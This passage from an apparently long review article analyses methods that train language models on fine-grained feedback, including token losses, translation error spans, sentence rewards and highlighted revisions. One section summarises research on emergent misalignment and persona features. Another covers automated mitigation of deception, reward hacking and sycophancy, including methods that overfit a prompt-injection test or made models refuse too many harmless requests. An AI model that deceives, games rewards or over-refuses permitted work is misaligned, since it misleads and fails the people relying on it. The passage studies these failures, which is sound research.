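Random variation also raises the absolute score. The models sample their answers, so even an untouched model, asked twice, would sometimes follow the feedback in only one answer, and the score counts this as change. Some of C3PO's 0.150 may be noise, but noise can't account for much of DPO's 0.517, since another method scored 0.133 on the same test.

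Stephan and colleagues also tried a stricter constraint. On out-of-scope prompts, they trained the new model to match the old model's full probabilities for each next token, rather than training it on the old model's answers. Adherence on in-scope prompts dropped substantially. They suggest that a model may need to change subtly elsewhere to learn the correction at all.

### The same marked tokens, different damage

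Zhang and colleagues used token-level marks made by software. Most of their experiments use T5 base, which has 220 million parameters and is very small by current standards. They fine-tuned one copy to summarise news articles and another to reply to online comments. About 21% of the summaries contained a hallucination, which here means a name or other entity that a program found in the summary but not in the article. An imperfect classifier found toxic passages in 8.2% of the replies. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its marks that are correct with the share of toxic passages it finds, was about 66 out of 100 on test data.

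The models then wrote outputs for the training inputs, the software marked the bad tokens, and the researchers trained the models using those marks. They measured how often the fault remained on test inputs and how similar each new output was to the model's output before training. Their main similarity measure was BLEU, which counts shared short sequences of words and gives identical texts a score of 100. They ran each method at nine strengths, which makes it possible to compare the methods at settings where they reduced the fault equally.

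The study used two existing losses as baselines, both with the same marks. Negative likelihood pushes down the log-probability of each marked token without limit. Unlikelihood minimises $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the marked token's probability, so it pushes the probability down less as $p$ approaches zero. Both add ordinary supervised training on the unmarked tokens. The study includes no preference-training condition, such as DPO or RLHF, so it compares ways of using token labels and can't show that token labels work better than preference training.

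The table shows results for the toxic replies at settings that removed at least three quarters of the fault. The bottom two rows are versions of Targeted Negative Training (TNT), which trains the model toward the delete-and-rescale distribution. Word repeats and stray question marks are counts over the whole test set.

| Method | Replies still toxic | BLEU | Replies left identical | Word repeats | Stray "??" |
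|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2% | 100 | 100% | 16 | 4 |
| Negative likelihood | 1.8% | 13.6 | 2% | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 20% | 23 | 1,122 |
| TNT, exact target on marked tokens only | 1.9% | 39.2 | 23% | 23 | 1 |
| TNT, exact target on all tokens | 1.0% | 60.2 | 40% | 21 | 3 |

The baselines removed the toxic words but introduced new faults. Where the original model wrote "I'm sorry, but I'm not a troll", the model trained with unlikelihood wrote "I'm sorry, but I'm not a ?? inbot". In the summaries, training with negative likelihood produced sentences with repeated words, such as "the the the", and word repeats rose from 76 to 1,297, a factor of 17. For replies, Zhang and colleagues report a factor of 38, but their counts rose from 16 to 287, which is a factor of 18. They also report stray question marks in 1.1% of summaries and 5.4% of replies after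 training with unlikelihood. The 1.1% doesn't match their counts either, since 324 cases among 11,301 test summaries is about 2.9%. The damage is large whichever figures are right, and it came from losses that used exactly the same annotations as TNT.

Results for fine-grained annotation always depend on the loss used to train on it. A researcher who trained on marked spans with negative likelihood alone could easily conclude that marking errors badly damages a model, but could conclude the opposite after training with TNT.

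The bottom three rows also suggest where the specificity came from. Unlikelihood and the first TNT version differ only in the loss on marked tokens, apart from tuned settings such as the learning rate. Changing that loss almost eliminated the stray question marks but raised BLEU only from 37 to 39. The two TNT versions differ in how they treat the unmarked tokens. The first raises the probability of each token the model wrote, while the second holds the whole set of next-token probabilities to the original. This second approach raised BLEU from 39 to 60. Most of the gain in similarity therefore came from the treatment of unmarked tokens, much as C3PO's came from prompts to which the feedback didn't apply.

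Even so, 40% of replies left identical is far from the ideal. The models always chose the most likely next token. If a reply contains no marked token, deleting unwanted alternatives and rescaling the rest leaves that choice unchanged at every step, so the reply should stay word for word the same. An ideal update would therefore have preserved nearly all of the original replies without a toxic passage, which made up about 92% of the total. The second TNT version in the table rewrote more than half of them, though many of these unrequested rewrites may be harmless.

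TNT's results on hallucination are weaker. Where hallucination fell by at least three quarters, the only TNT version that Zhang and colleagues list has a BLEU of 49, against 50 for unlikelihood, and a similar share of faulty summaries. It did introduce fewer new faults, with 67 stray question marks against 324. TNT does better when less hallucination has to be removed. The versions that try to preserve the whole distribution can exceed a BLEU of 54 on summaries, which neither baseline reached at any strength. But the version that changed the model least could remove only part of the hallucination, which fits what Stephan and colleagues saw when they tightened their constraint.

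TNT's lead was even smaller on a larger model, a version of PaLM 2 with one billion parameters. TNT gave the better trade-off until about half the hallucinations were gone. Beyond that point, the baselines stayed closer to the original text but produced many more obvious disfluencies.

One method in the study uses labels for whole outputs. Zhang and colleagues removed every summary with a hallucination from the training data and fine-tuned T5 on the rest. Hallucinations fell from 21.3% to 13.6%, with a BLEU of 48. TNT changed the text by about the same amount and reduced hallucinations to 3.7%. This comparison can't separate the effect of finer labels from the effect of training on the model's own words, because the filtered data were the dataset's own summaries and TNT used the model's. The source of the training text mattered a good deal in the toxicity experiment, where TNT's area under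 the curve of similarity against fault reduction was 73.9 when it trained on the model's own outputs and 41.9 when it trained on comments from elsewhere.

All the test inputs came from the task the model had trained on, so the experiments did not measure whether its behaviour changed on other tasks.

### When narrow training spreads

Research since 2025 has found much larger changes, on subjects much further from the training data. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first found this in models fine-tuned on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, shows that fine-tuning on incorrect answers in many other fields has the same effect, which also occurs with reinforcement learning and in models without safety training.

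*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each narrowly fine-tuned in one field (medicine, finance or sport). Each model answered 168 prompts from outside these fields, eight times per prompt. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

Such rates alone do not show how much training changed a model, so the researchers also compared each model with its starting point. They took fixed pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned, and checked whether fine-tuning had raised the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. It had in 149 of 150 comparisons in the main set and in 27 of 30 in a validation set. The near-perfect result in the main set is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fixed answers came from the medical model and the researchers had picked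 that set from its outputs. But the shift also appears in the finance and sports models, which had not written those answers.

The leading explanation involves persona features. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable property of text, and a persona feature corresponds to a type of character. Models develop these features during their initial training, which includes text about many kinds of characters, some of them unpleasant. On this account, fine-tuning on bad medical advice strengthens a feature for a character who would give such advice, which makes the model behave badly on other subjects too.

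Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the idea in four open models. Fine-tuning had strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and personas from jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. The researchers then adjusted single features directly. This made well-behaved models give misaligned answers at rates of up to 62%, and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misalignment. Because the researchers changed the features themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that the relevant structure can be extracted from a model before any fine-tuning, and cites findings that separately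 trained models converge on nearly the same direction.

If the explanation is right, a change will spread whenever the easiest way to lower the loss is to strengthen a feature shared by many behaviours, however precisely the annotator marked the failure. These experiments did not test that prediction, because they did not compare marked spans with whole answers. They also fine-tuned models on deliberately bad material, whereas annotation usually pushes a model towards better behaviour, and in smaller steps.

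Some evidence suggests that improvements can spread too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of benign data reversed emergent misalignment, even when the data was unrelated to alignment. This result is desirable, but it is still a large off-target effect, because training on one kind of text changed behaviour on a very different kind.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the spread instead of undoing it afterwards. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning, looking for a solution that fitted the training data without the broad misalignment. They found no strong run that was better aligned on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on training prompts and on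 evaluation prompts. A search on one fine-tuning can't rule out a narrow solution, but the results suggest that gentler training alone won't produce one. C3PO kept its changes fairly narrow by changing the data and the loss, but its feedback concerned habits such as emojis and code formatting, so its results don't show whether the same approach would contain emergent misalignment.

### Checking for side effects in 2026

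*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the newest of these studies and checks for several kinds of damage. It gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of inventing training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents worked on one failure at a time, in open models with two to seven billion parameters, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Their methods drew mostly on templates, public datasets and the model's own outputs. The study is useful here for how it measured side effects, though it does not compare kinds of human annotation.

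Every trained model answered 300 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify. A method failed if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. All ten reported methods passed.

General knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten methods, and mathematics scores held steady or rose for seven, although the method against reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for what the user wants) lowered mathematics scores by 10 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. With only 200 prompts, the check can't reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, and Chen and colleagues say that passing it rules out a collapse but does not certify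 that ability is unchanged.

Instruction-following fell in all ten runs. If training had no effect on it, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The actual chance is higher, because all the runs share the same test prompts and several share a starting model, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss. It would not have been visible in a study of one failure, because any single drop could be noise. Another version of the paper still has an earlier title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), and its abstract describes the methods as "preserving general capability". The version with the newer title has "largely preserving", which fits the instruction-following results better.

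Most of the agents' methods included the ingredient that mattered in 2024. About 63% added a term or some ordinary data to keep the model near its original behaviour, and 55% used matched examples that differ only in the relevant respect, such as the same question with and without pressure from the user. Chen and colleagues did not remove these ingredients one at a time to measure how much each limited side effects.

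Experiments found that a repair can be too narrow. A team of agents tried to improve a model's score on a single test of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document hijack the model. Their best method closed 71% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. On a second test of the same failure it closed only 2% of the gap, and on a third the gap grew by 12%. Someone who saw only the first result would have concluded that the method had a strong target effect, but the model had learned something closer to the format of that test.

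The clearest unwanted change was an increase in refusals. A model that declines more requests will comply with fewer jailbreaks, so Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. In runs that used the HarmBench jailbreak test, the rejected methods had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted ones, so they would have looked better without this check. In the worst cases, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

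Another limitation of the main runs was that each tracked a single failure, so no score would have shown if a method made a model more honest but also more willing to help with dangerous tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two longer experiments on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, in which another AI model rated ten kinds of misbehaviour in the same set of conversations. Small trade-offs were common. For example, 135 of 340 trained versions of the 32-billion-parameter model helped more with harmful tasks. But a check for statistically significant worsening on any of the ten found it only twice in that model and never in the larger one. The agents were trying to improve all ten at once, so these results show that the improvements are compatible, but not whether repairing one failure alone would have left the other nine unchanged.

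In these runs, too, the serious conflict was with helpfulness. The best accepted version of the smaller model reached 21.6 on a combined score where 100 means no misbehaviour of any kind. The agents found a version that reached 48.0, but it and every version that scored between the two refused too many harmless requests.

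## Do marked errors help more than whole-answer scores drawn from the same annotations?

One way to test whether the location of an error matters is to remove the locations from detailed annotations and train on what is left. The translation study *Learning from others' mistakes* comes close to this. Professional translators had marked the errors in each translation and graded their severity, and adding up the penalties gives one score for the whole translation. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on the marked errors, using a method they call Training with Annotations, and others on scores made from the same marks. The model trained on marked errors did better, by a large margin over DPO in one language pair but only a small margin over a much simpler use of the scores.

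Suppose one translation has a major error and two minor ones. With penalties of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, its total is 7. Another translation of the same sentence with seven minor errors also totals 7, so a method that uses only totals can't tell them apart. If a third translation totals 12, DPO can pair it with the first, with the first as the preferred answer. Training then raises the probability of everything in the first translation, including its major error, which the marks would have identified as something to avoid.

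### What the loss does to one marked error

The annotated data contained about 28,000 translations from English to German and about 31,000 from Chinese to English. They came from systems that other teams had entered in the annual WMT translation competition. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 602 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

The loss on a marked span is $-|w|\log(1-P)$, where $P$ is the span's probability and $|w|$ its severity weight. For a span of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, $P$ is their product, 0.162, so with a weight of 1 the loss is 0.177.

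Training changes a token's probability through its logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. Differentiating the loss gives the size of the downward push on the logit of each token $t$ in the span:

$$|w|\,\frac{P}{1-P}\,(1-p_t)$$

The first two factors are the same for every token in the span, and only $1-p_t$ differs. Here $P/(1-P)$ is 0.193, so the pushes are 0.019, 0.155 and 0.019, and the middle token gets 80% of the total.

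Penalising each token separately with the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p_t)$, gives nearly the opposite result. The push on each logit equals $p_t$, which is 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 for the three tokens, so the middle token gets only 10% of the total. The difference matters for tokens such as "guise" in the earlier example, which are good continuations of a bad start.

The span loss is also robust to some careless highlighting. If the annotator had also highlighted a harmless word with a probability of 0.95, that word would have received about 5% of the total push. This is useful because annotators often disagree about where an error begins and ends. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two people's error spans overlapped with an F1 score of at most 0.51, where 1 would mean complete agreement.

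But the loss pushes hardest on the token in a span to which the model gives the lowest probability, regardless of which word the annotator considers wrong. If the model gave the wrong word a high probability and an apt but unusual word a low one, most of the push lands on the apt word. The push also weakens as the span becomes less likely. By the time the middle token's probability has fallen to 0.02, the total push is a tenth of what it was. A long span gets little push from the start, since thirty tokens at 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.001. The loss would therefore lose its strength if applied to a whole translation.

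As in the blood pressure example, the model gets ordinary supervised training on correct text only up to the first error. If a translation reads "The bench was open until four o'clock" where the German *Bank* means a financial bank, the loss excludes everything after "bench".

### How much did the marks add?

Two trained metrics, MetricX and COMET, scored the translations. MetricX predicts the penalty that annotators would give, on a scale from 0 to 25, so lower is better. For COMET, higher is better. These are the MetricX results for English to German:

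| Training method | Human translations added to the data | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs built from the scores | No | 3.792 |
| Span method | No | 2.944 |
| Supervised training on translations with good scores | Yes | 2.950 |
| Span method | Yes | 2.882 |

The span method beats DPO by 0.848, a little less than one minor error per translation. It beats filtered supervised training by 0.068, or roughly one minor error in every 15 translations. The filtered method gets nearly all of the benefit, though it uses the score only to decide which translations are good enough to imitate. The span method also beat supervised training that used all the outputs, and a sequence-level version of itself trained only on whole-translation scores.

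In Chinese-to-English translation, the span method and DPO were almost equal on MetricX, but the span method was well ahead on COMET. Whether marked errors appeared to help in this language pair therefore depended on the metric.

The span and score-based methods used the same translators' annotations of the same outputs, so the span method did not benefit from better annotators or easier examples. The comparison may even favour the score-based methods, because a score added up from carefully marked errors is probably more reliable than a quick overall preference. But it can't show which label is the better use of an annotator's time, because these scores required translators to mark every error, which nobody would ask for in practice if they only wanted the total.

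However, the methods differ in more than the information they receive. The span method uses a different loss from DPO and includes supervised training on correct text, which DPO does not. DPO's score also depended on how the researchers built the pairs. The filtered method is closer to the span method, since both imitate good text, and the gap between those two is small. But Zhang and colleagues ran the filtered method and the sequence-level version only with human translations added. Those translations are good examples for any method to imitate, so they may have hidden some of the value of the marks. Without human translations, the span method scored 2.944, practically the same as the filtered method with them.

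Another weakness is that the model was trained on other systems' outputs. Many of the marked errors may be ones it would rarely make, and the span loss has almost no effect on an error that is already improbable. In the Targeted Negative Training experiments, a model's own outputs were much better training material than text from elsewhere. The translation results may therefore understate how much marking errors can help, though training on the model's own outputs might have helped DPO too.

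MetricX's developers had also tuned it on the same collection of error annotations. A model trained on those annotations may learn the annotators' habits, and MetricX may score those habits highly whether or not they improve a translation. This could favour the span method, which takes more detail from the annotations, or DPO and the filtered method, which train on the totals that MetricX learned to predict. The overlap makes all the MetricX scores less trustworthy, and it casts much more doubt on a gap of 0.068 than on one of 0.848.

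None of this bears directly on specificity, which Zhang and colleagues neither aimed for nor measured.

### The same reward, delivered earlier

Wu and colleagues published the best-known earlier case for fine-grained feedback in 2023. Most accounts of their work focus on its human annotations, but a smaller experiment in it isolates the effect of the feedback's location almost perfectly. They trained GPT-2 large to write less toxic continuations of prompts known to provoke toxic text. The reward came from Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on human labels that scores text from 0 to 1, so the experiment needed no new human annotation.

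In the whole-answer condition, the model received one reward at the end, equal to one minus the toxicity score. In the fine-grained condition, Perspective scored the text after each sentence, and the reward for that sentence was the drop in the toxicity score since the previous sentence. Suppose the score is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.7 after the second and 0.6 after the third. With a starting score of zero, the three rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and 0.1. They add up to −0.6, while the whole-answer reward is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

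These totals differ by exactly one, as they do for every possible answer, because the intermediate scores cancel in the sum. The two conditions therefore rank whole answers identically. The only difference is that the fine-grained feedback shows, sentence by sentence, where the toxicity arose.

| | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
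| A reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity here is the worst score among four samples, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly another model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the text, and lower values roughly indicate more fluent text. Rewarding each sentence cut toxicity by 58% and raised perplexity by 2%, compared with 32% and 23% for rewarding the whole text.

This is the closest these studies come to direct evidence that locating errors makes a change more specific, but the evidence is narrow. Perplexity is an average, so it could stay level even if the model changed the subject of every sentence. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, and Perspective supplied both the training reward and the test score, so the model may have learned to avoid whatever Perspective detects. Wu and colleagues also tuned each condition separately, choosing settings that gave similar perplexity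 on development data. This makes the comparison fairer, but it left the whole-text condition with a KL penalty three times as strong.

### Three kinds of fault in long answers

For their main experiment, Wu and colleagues collected human labels on answers to factual questions. The model, T5-large, wrote each answer from several Wikipedia passages. They first trained it on 1,000 human-written answers. Then 15 workers who had passed a qualification test gave feedback on its answers to about 2,850 other questions.

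For the fine-grained labels, a worker read one answer and marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, false or unsupported by the passages. The worker also noted missing information and rewrote the answer to fix these problems. For the preference labels, workers from the same group read four answers to a question and compared all six pairs. Both tasks paid $1.65 on average and took about six minutes, so this comparison, unlike the translation study, holds annotation time roughly constant.

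The workers rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error. When two people annotated the same 300 examples, they agreed on whether a sub-sentence (text between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant or repetitive in 83% of cases, and on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%. Wu and colleagues therefore discarded the exact spans and trained their reward models to judge sub-sentences and sentences, which requires only the rough location of each error.

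The relevance and factuality reward models, two of the three, scored each segment +1 if they classified it as free of errors and −1 otherwise. PPO training used these scores and the completeness score as rewards, each with a fixed weight. The preference condition also used PPO, but with a single reward model trained on 14,981 pairs.

| Model | Sub-sentences without irrelevance or repetition | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
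|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Preference training | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Fine-grained training | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

Preference training made the answers more factual and more complete but also less relevant. Fine-grained training improved factuality and completeness further, with no loss of relevance. The figures come from the same reward models that guided the fine-grained training, which gives it an advantage. But workers who marked errors in 200 test answers found the same pattern, including more irrelevance after preference training than before.

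The workers also compared the answers directly. On completeness, fine-grained training won 19.5% of comparisons and lost 9.5%, and the rest were ties. With 200 examples, that is 39 wins to 19, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On overall quality, it won 30.5% and lost 24.5%, or 61 wins to 49. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. So there is better evidence that fine-grained training reduced the listed faults than that people liked the answers more.

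The preference condition may have been weaker than it needed to be. Its reward model predicted the workers' choices in only 57.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The completeness model reached 70.9% on its own pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall comparisons of long answers are ambiguous and subjective, which is plausible. Another possible reason is that the four answers were sampled from the same small model and may often have been almost equally good. Preferences between more varied answers might have produced a better reward model.

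The fine-grained condition also used data other than marked errors. Wu and colleagues trained its completeness model on comparisons they constructed automatically, using the workers' rewritten answers as a guide to what information each answer should contain. Part of the improvement therefore came from rewriting, and the completeness reward itself covers a whole answer.

### One weight changed, several behaviours moved

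If each reward controlled a separate behaviour, a developer could adjust the weight on one reward and change only the behaviour it controls. Wu and colleagues varied the weight on the relevance reward and kept the weights on factuality and completeness fixed. They present this as a way to customise a model, and it is, but it changed more than the relevance of the model's answers.

| Weight on relevance | Sub-sentences without irrelevance or repetition | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
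|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 109.6 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 74.9 |

Raising the relevance reward's weight from 0.3 to 0.4 improved relevance by 12.4 percentage points, but it also made the answers 24% shorter, much less complete, and less factual by 5.6 points. Wu and colleagues explain that the relevance reward discourages the model from copying background information from the passages, so it answers more directly, with less supporting text, and makes more factual mistakes.

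Removing a reward had even larger effects. Without the relevance reward, average response length on the development questions rose from 102 to 179, because the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality reward, training on the relevance and completeness rewards lowered the share of sentences free of factual errors to 64.0%, from 73.5% before any reinforcement learning.

The separate reward for relevance makes the earlier comparison with preference training weaker evidence that fine-grained training changes behaviour specifically. Fine-grained training kept relevance steady while it improved factuality, but relevance collapsed when its reward was absent. The three rewards limited one another's effects. A behaviour without its own reward, such as tone or politeness, would have been protected only by the general KL penalty.

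### Written critiques and finer rewards

Later methods have mostly replaced the human annotator with a model. In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a critique of an answer and then quote the good and poor passages the critique referred to. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to produce the same kind of critique and marks. During PPO training, each token in a good passage received a reward of +1, each token in a poor passage −1, and every other token 0.

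They compared this with DPO, with PPO using one score per answer, and with a version of their method in which GPT-4o marked passages without reasoning about the answer first.

| Training method | Summaries: overlap with human-written ones (ROUGE-L) | Programs that passed their tests | Wins on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0% | 32.6% |
| PPO with one score | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
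| Marked passages, no reasoning first | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6% |
| Marked passages, with reasoning | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7% |

In AlpacaEval, a language model judges answers to general instructions. The full method came first on all three tasks. The version without reasoning beat DPO on summaries but did worse than DPO on the other two tasks. On code, it also did worse than the Llama model before this training, which passed 61.1%. So the same kind of label from the same annotating model could help or hurt, depending on how carefully that model had chosen the passages.

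An extra experiment on summaries, in which the researchers labelled individual tokens instead of passages, supports this. About 70% of tokens received a label, many of them function words, and ROUGE-L fell to 0.196, about the same as after supervised training alone and far below the 0.262 from a single score. More feedback gave worse results when much of it was on words unrelated to the summary's quality. Human feedback, mapped to passages in the same way, reached 0.286, nearly as high as GPT-4o's. That result came from one summarisation dataset, so it is weak evidence that people and GPT-4o are interchangeable here.

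The comparison with DPO and PPO is much less controlled than the one in the translation study. The passage marks came from GPT-4o, while the baselines used preference labels from existing datasets or, for code, from whether programs passed their tests. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the information about good answers in GPT-4o's feedback, which would have helped in any format. A matched control would reduce GPT-4o's critiques to a single score and train PPO on that.

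Wang and colleagues also describe their updates as precise, and illustrate this with a programming problem in which their method repaired the faulty lines and PPO did not. They did not measure whether the model's behaviour on other tasks stayed the same. The full method improved the score on general reasoning questions from the untrained model's 80.5% to 84.4%, which suggests that the changes were broad.

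Other researchers assign rewards to units between the token and the whole answer. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) uses short segments, on the grounds that a segment carries more complete meaning than a token and still gives more frequent feedback than a score at the end. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) reward sentences in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*. Their reward model learns from ordinary preferences between whole answers, without any marked errors.

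Their reward for each sentence is again the score of the text up to the end of the sentence minus the score up to its beginning. If every sentence counted equally, the intermediate scores would cancel and leave only the whole-answer score, as in the toxicity experiment, so the model learns how much weight to give each sentence. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the sentence-level model was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for a whole-answer model trained on the same data and 76.4% for a token-level model.

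Qiu and colleagues then used these rewards to train a three-billion-parameter language model. It won 58.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons against a model trained with whole-answer rewards. Correcting for answer length reduced this to 51.4%, so most of the apparent improvement was associated with longer answers.

They also tried taking sentence rewards from a reward model trained only to score complete answers. This worked badly. The model trained with proper sentence rewards beat the one trained with these rewards 76.5% of the time, or 59.5% after the length correction. Perspective could score unfinished text well enough in the toxicity experiment, perhaps because an insult is recognisable before the text ends. It is harder to judge whether an unfinished explanation will be good, and the reward model had not been trained on unfinished answers.

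One of their comparisons closely resembles the translation study. They used the same sentence-level reward model in two ways, either giving each sentence its own reward or adding the rewards into a single score at the end. Separate rewards won 55.8% of comparisons, and 53.4% after the length correction. With 805 prompts, chance alone could move such a figure by about 3.5 points in either direction. Keeping judgements from the same source separate seems to have helped a little, but a difference this small could be noise.

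## Do highlighted passages help more than choosing the better of two answers?

CH-Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained some copies of a model on choices between two answers, and others on revisions of passages that people had highlighted. Human comparisons suggest that the best model trained on highlights would beat the one trained on choices about 73% of the time, with a plausible range of 51% to 81%. However, the models learned from the highlights only through rewritten answers, and the researchers did not test rewriting without highlights.

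### From highlights to revision pairs

GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, each about a document such as a Wikipedia article, a news story, a scientific paper or a Yelp review. It was instructed to make them difficult and creative, so one asks for a staff training programme based on a single restaurant review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, wrote the answers.

Annotators saw two answers side by side and marked the passages they liked and disliked. The list of reasons for disliking a passage had 19 options to tick, from "It credits the wrong source for a claim" to "I just disagree with it", and a box for anything else. At the end, annotators chose the better answer.

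The training data came from 277 answers with 1,303 disliked spans, or 4.7 per answer. Llama repaired one span at a time, so an answer with four disliked spans produced a chain of five versions and four revision pairs. The method treats the later version in each pair as the preferred answer, assuming that it is better.

Llama's rewrites changed more than the faults required. In an answer about a disappointed customer at a nacho restaurant, one sentence about generous toppings became two longer ones about well-covered chips and attention to detail. Llama was supposed to keep each passage at roughly its original length unless the feedback clearly called for a change. Preference training on such an answer rewards everything that changed, including the extra length.

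### Seven models compared

Human judges compared answers from the original Llama model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and five versions with preference training on different kinds of pairs. The table leaves out the version with only supervised fine-tuning, which showed no gain.

| Training pairs | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Elo score | Implied win rate against the A/B model |
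|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | – | 1383 | 38% |
| A/B pairs | The answer an annotator chose | The other answer | 1465 | 50% |
| First edits | Version with one span repaired | Original | 1525 | 59% |
| Full rewrites | Version with every span repaired | Original | 1612 | 70% |
| Stepwise edits | Each later version | The version before it | 1634 | 73% |
| Stepwise edits, cut to equal numbers | Each later version | The version before it | 1620 | 71% |

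Elo scores come from chess and reduce many pairwise contests to one number per player. If model $i$ has score $R_i$ and model $j$ has score $R_j$, the probability that $i$ wins is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a draw counts as half a win. The stepwise model leads the A/B model by 169 points, so its probability of winning is $1/(1 + 10^{-169/400})$, or about 73%. A score such as 1634 is meaningful only relative to the other models' scores.

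To estimate the uncertainty, CH-Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of the test prompts, with replacement, and recalculated the scores each time. They kept all the judgements on a prompt together, because judgements on the same prompt aren't independent. In the middle 95% of samples, the stepwise model's lead over the A/B model ran from 4 to 247 points, which converts to win rates of 51% to 81%. So the stepwise model is probably better, but it could be much better or hardly better. More judgements per pair of models would narrow that range.

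CH-Wang and colleagues also claim in their abstract that the method outperforms training on full rewrites, but its 22-point lead in the human scores, a win rate of 53%, was not statistically significant. Full rewrites alone led A/B pairs by 147 points, so most of the advantage over A/B pairs doesn't depend on splitting the revision into steps.

The results for small edits are harder to interpret. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that marking even one span per answer can work well, because the stepwise model lost only 14 points when they cut its training pairs to equal numbers. But those pairs came from chains in which annotators had marked every passage they disliked, so a pair from the middle of a chain already contains repairs that depended on other highlights. The first-edits model is closer to training on one highlight per answer, and it scored 95 points lower than the reduced stepwise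 model.

Even that may underestimate how much a single highlight helps. In the abstract, CH-Wang and colleagues describe rewriting from left to right, so the first edit would always repair the earliest disliked passage. The appendix instead describes numbering the spans at random, with instructions to rewrite them in that order. Either way, the first edit may not fix the worst fault, which an annotator allowed only one highlight would probably choose.

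### Did the A/B model get a fair chance?

The A/B model didn't get the supervised stage that the other preference-trained models had. That stage gave no gain on its own, so it probably doesn't explain the 169-point lead. It could still have helped when combined with preference training, for example by making rewritten answers more probable beforehand. A clean comparison would include the stage for every model or for none. The study lacks several other controls as well.

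The number of pairs is a less likely explanation for the stepwise model's lead. With four pairs per update, one pass through the 1,303 stepwise pairs takes 326 updates, compared with about 70 for the 277 A/B pairs. But the model trained on the reduced stepwise set, which removes this advantage, still led the A/B model by 155 points.

It is less clear how 277 annotated answers correspond to 277 A/B pairs. Each choice involves two answers, so 277 answers should give about 139 pairs. The totals would match if annotators compared 277 pairs and Llama rewrote only one answer from each, if the A/B pairs came from a larger pool, or if several people judged some of the same pairs. In the last case, the A/B model would have seen fewer different answers than the number of pairs suggests.

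The explanation affects the claim about annotation time. Highlighting and choosing together took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 seconds for choosing alone. If the 277 highlighted answers came from 139 pairs, annotating them took about 17.5 hours, compared with about 32 hours for 277 plain choices. The A/B model would then have done worse despite nearly twice as much human work. If both methods used 277 pairs, highlighting and choosing took about 35 hours and choosing alone took about 32, so highlighting gave a better model with slightly more work.

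Seven minutes is a long time for a plain choice, but with either method annotators probably spent most of their time reading the question, the source document and two long answers. On short answers that take a minute to compare, highlighting and ticking reasons could add much more than 9% to the annotation time. The A/B choices may also have been unusually well considered, because annotators made them after highlighting and were told to think about what they had marked. That would make the A/B model a stronger baseline than one trained on quick preferences.

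### Different people highlighted different passages

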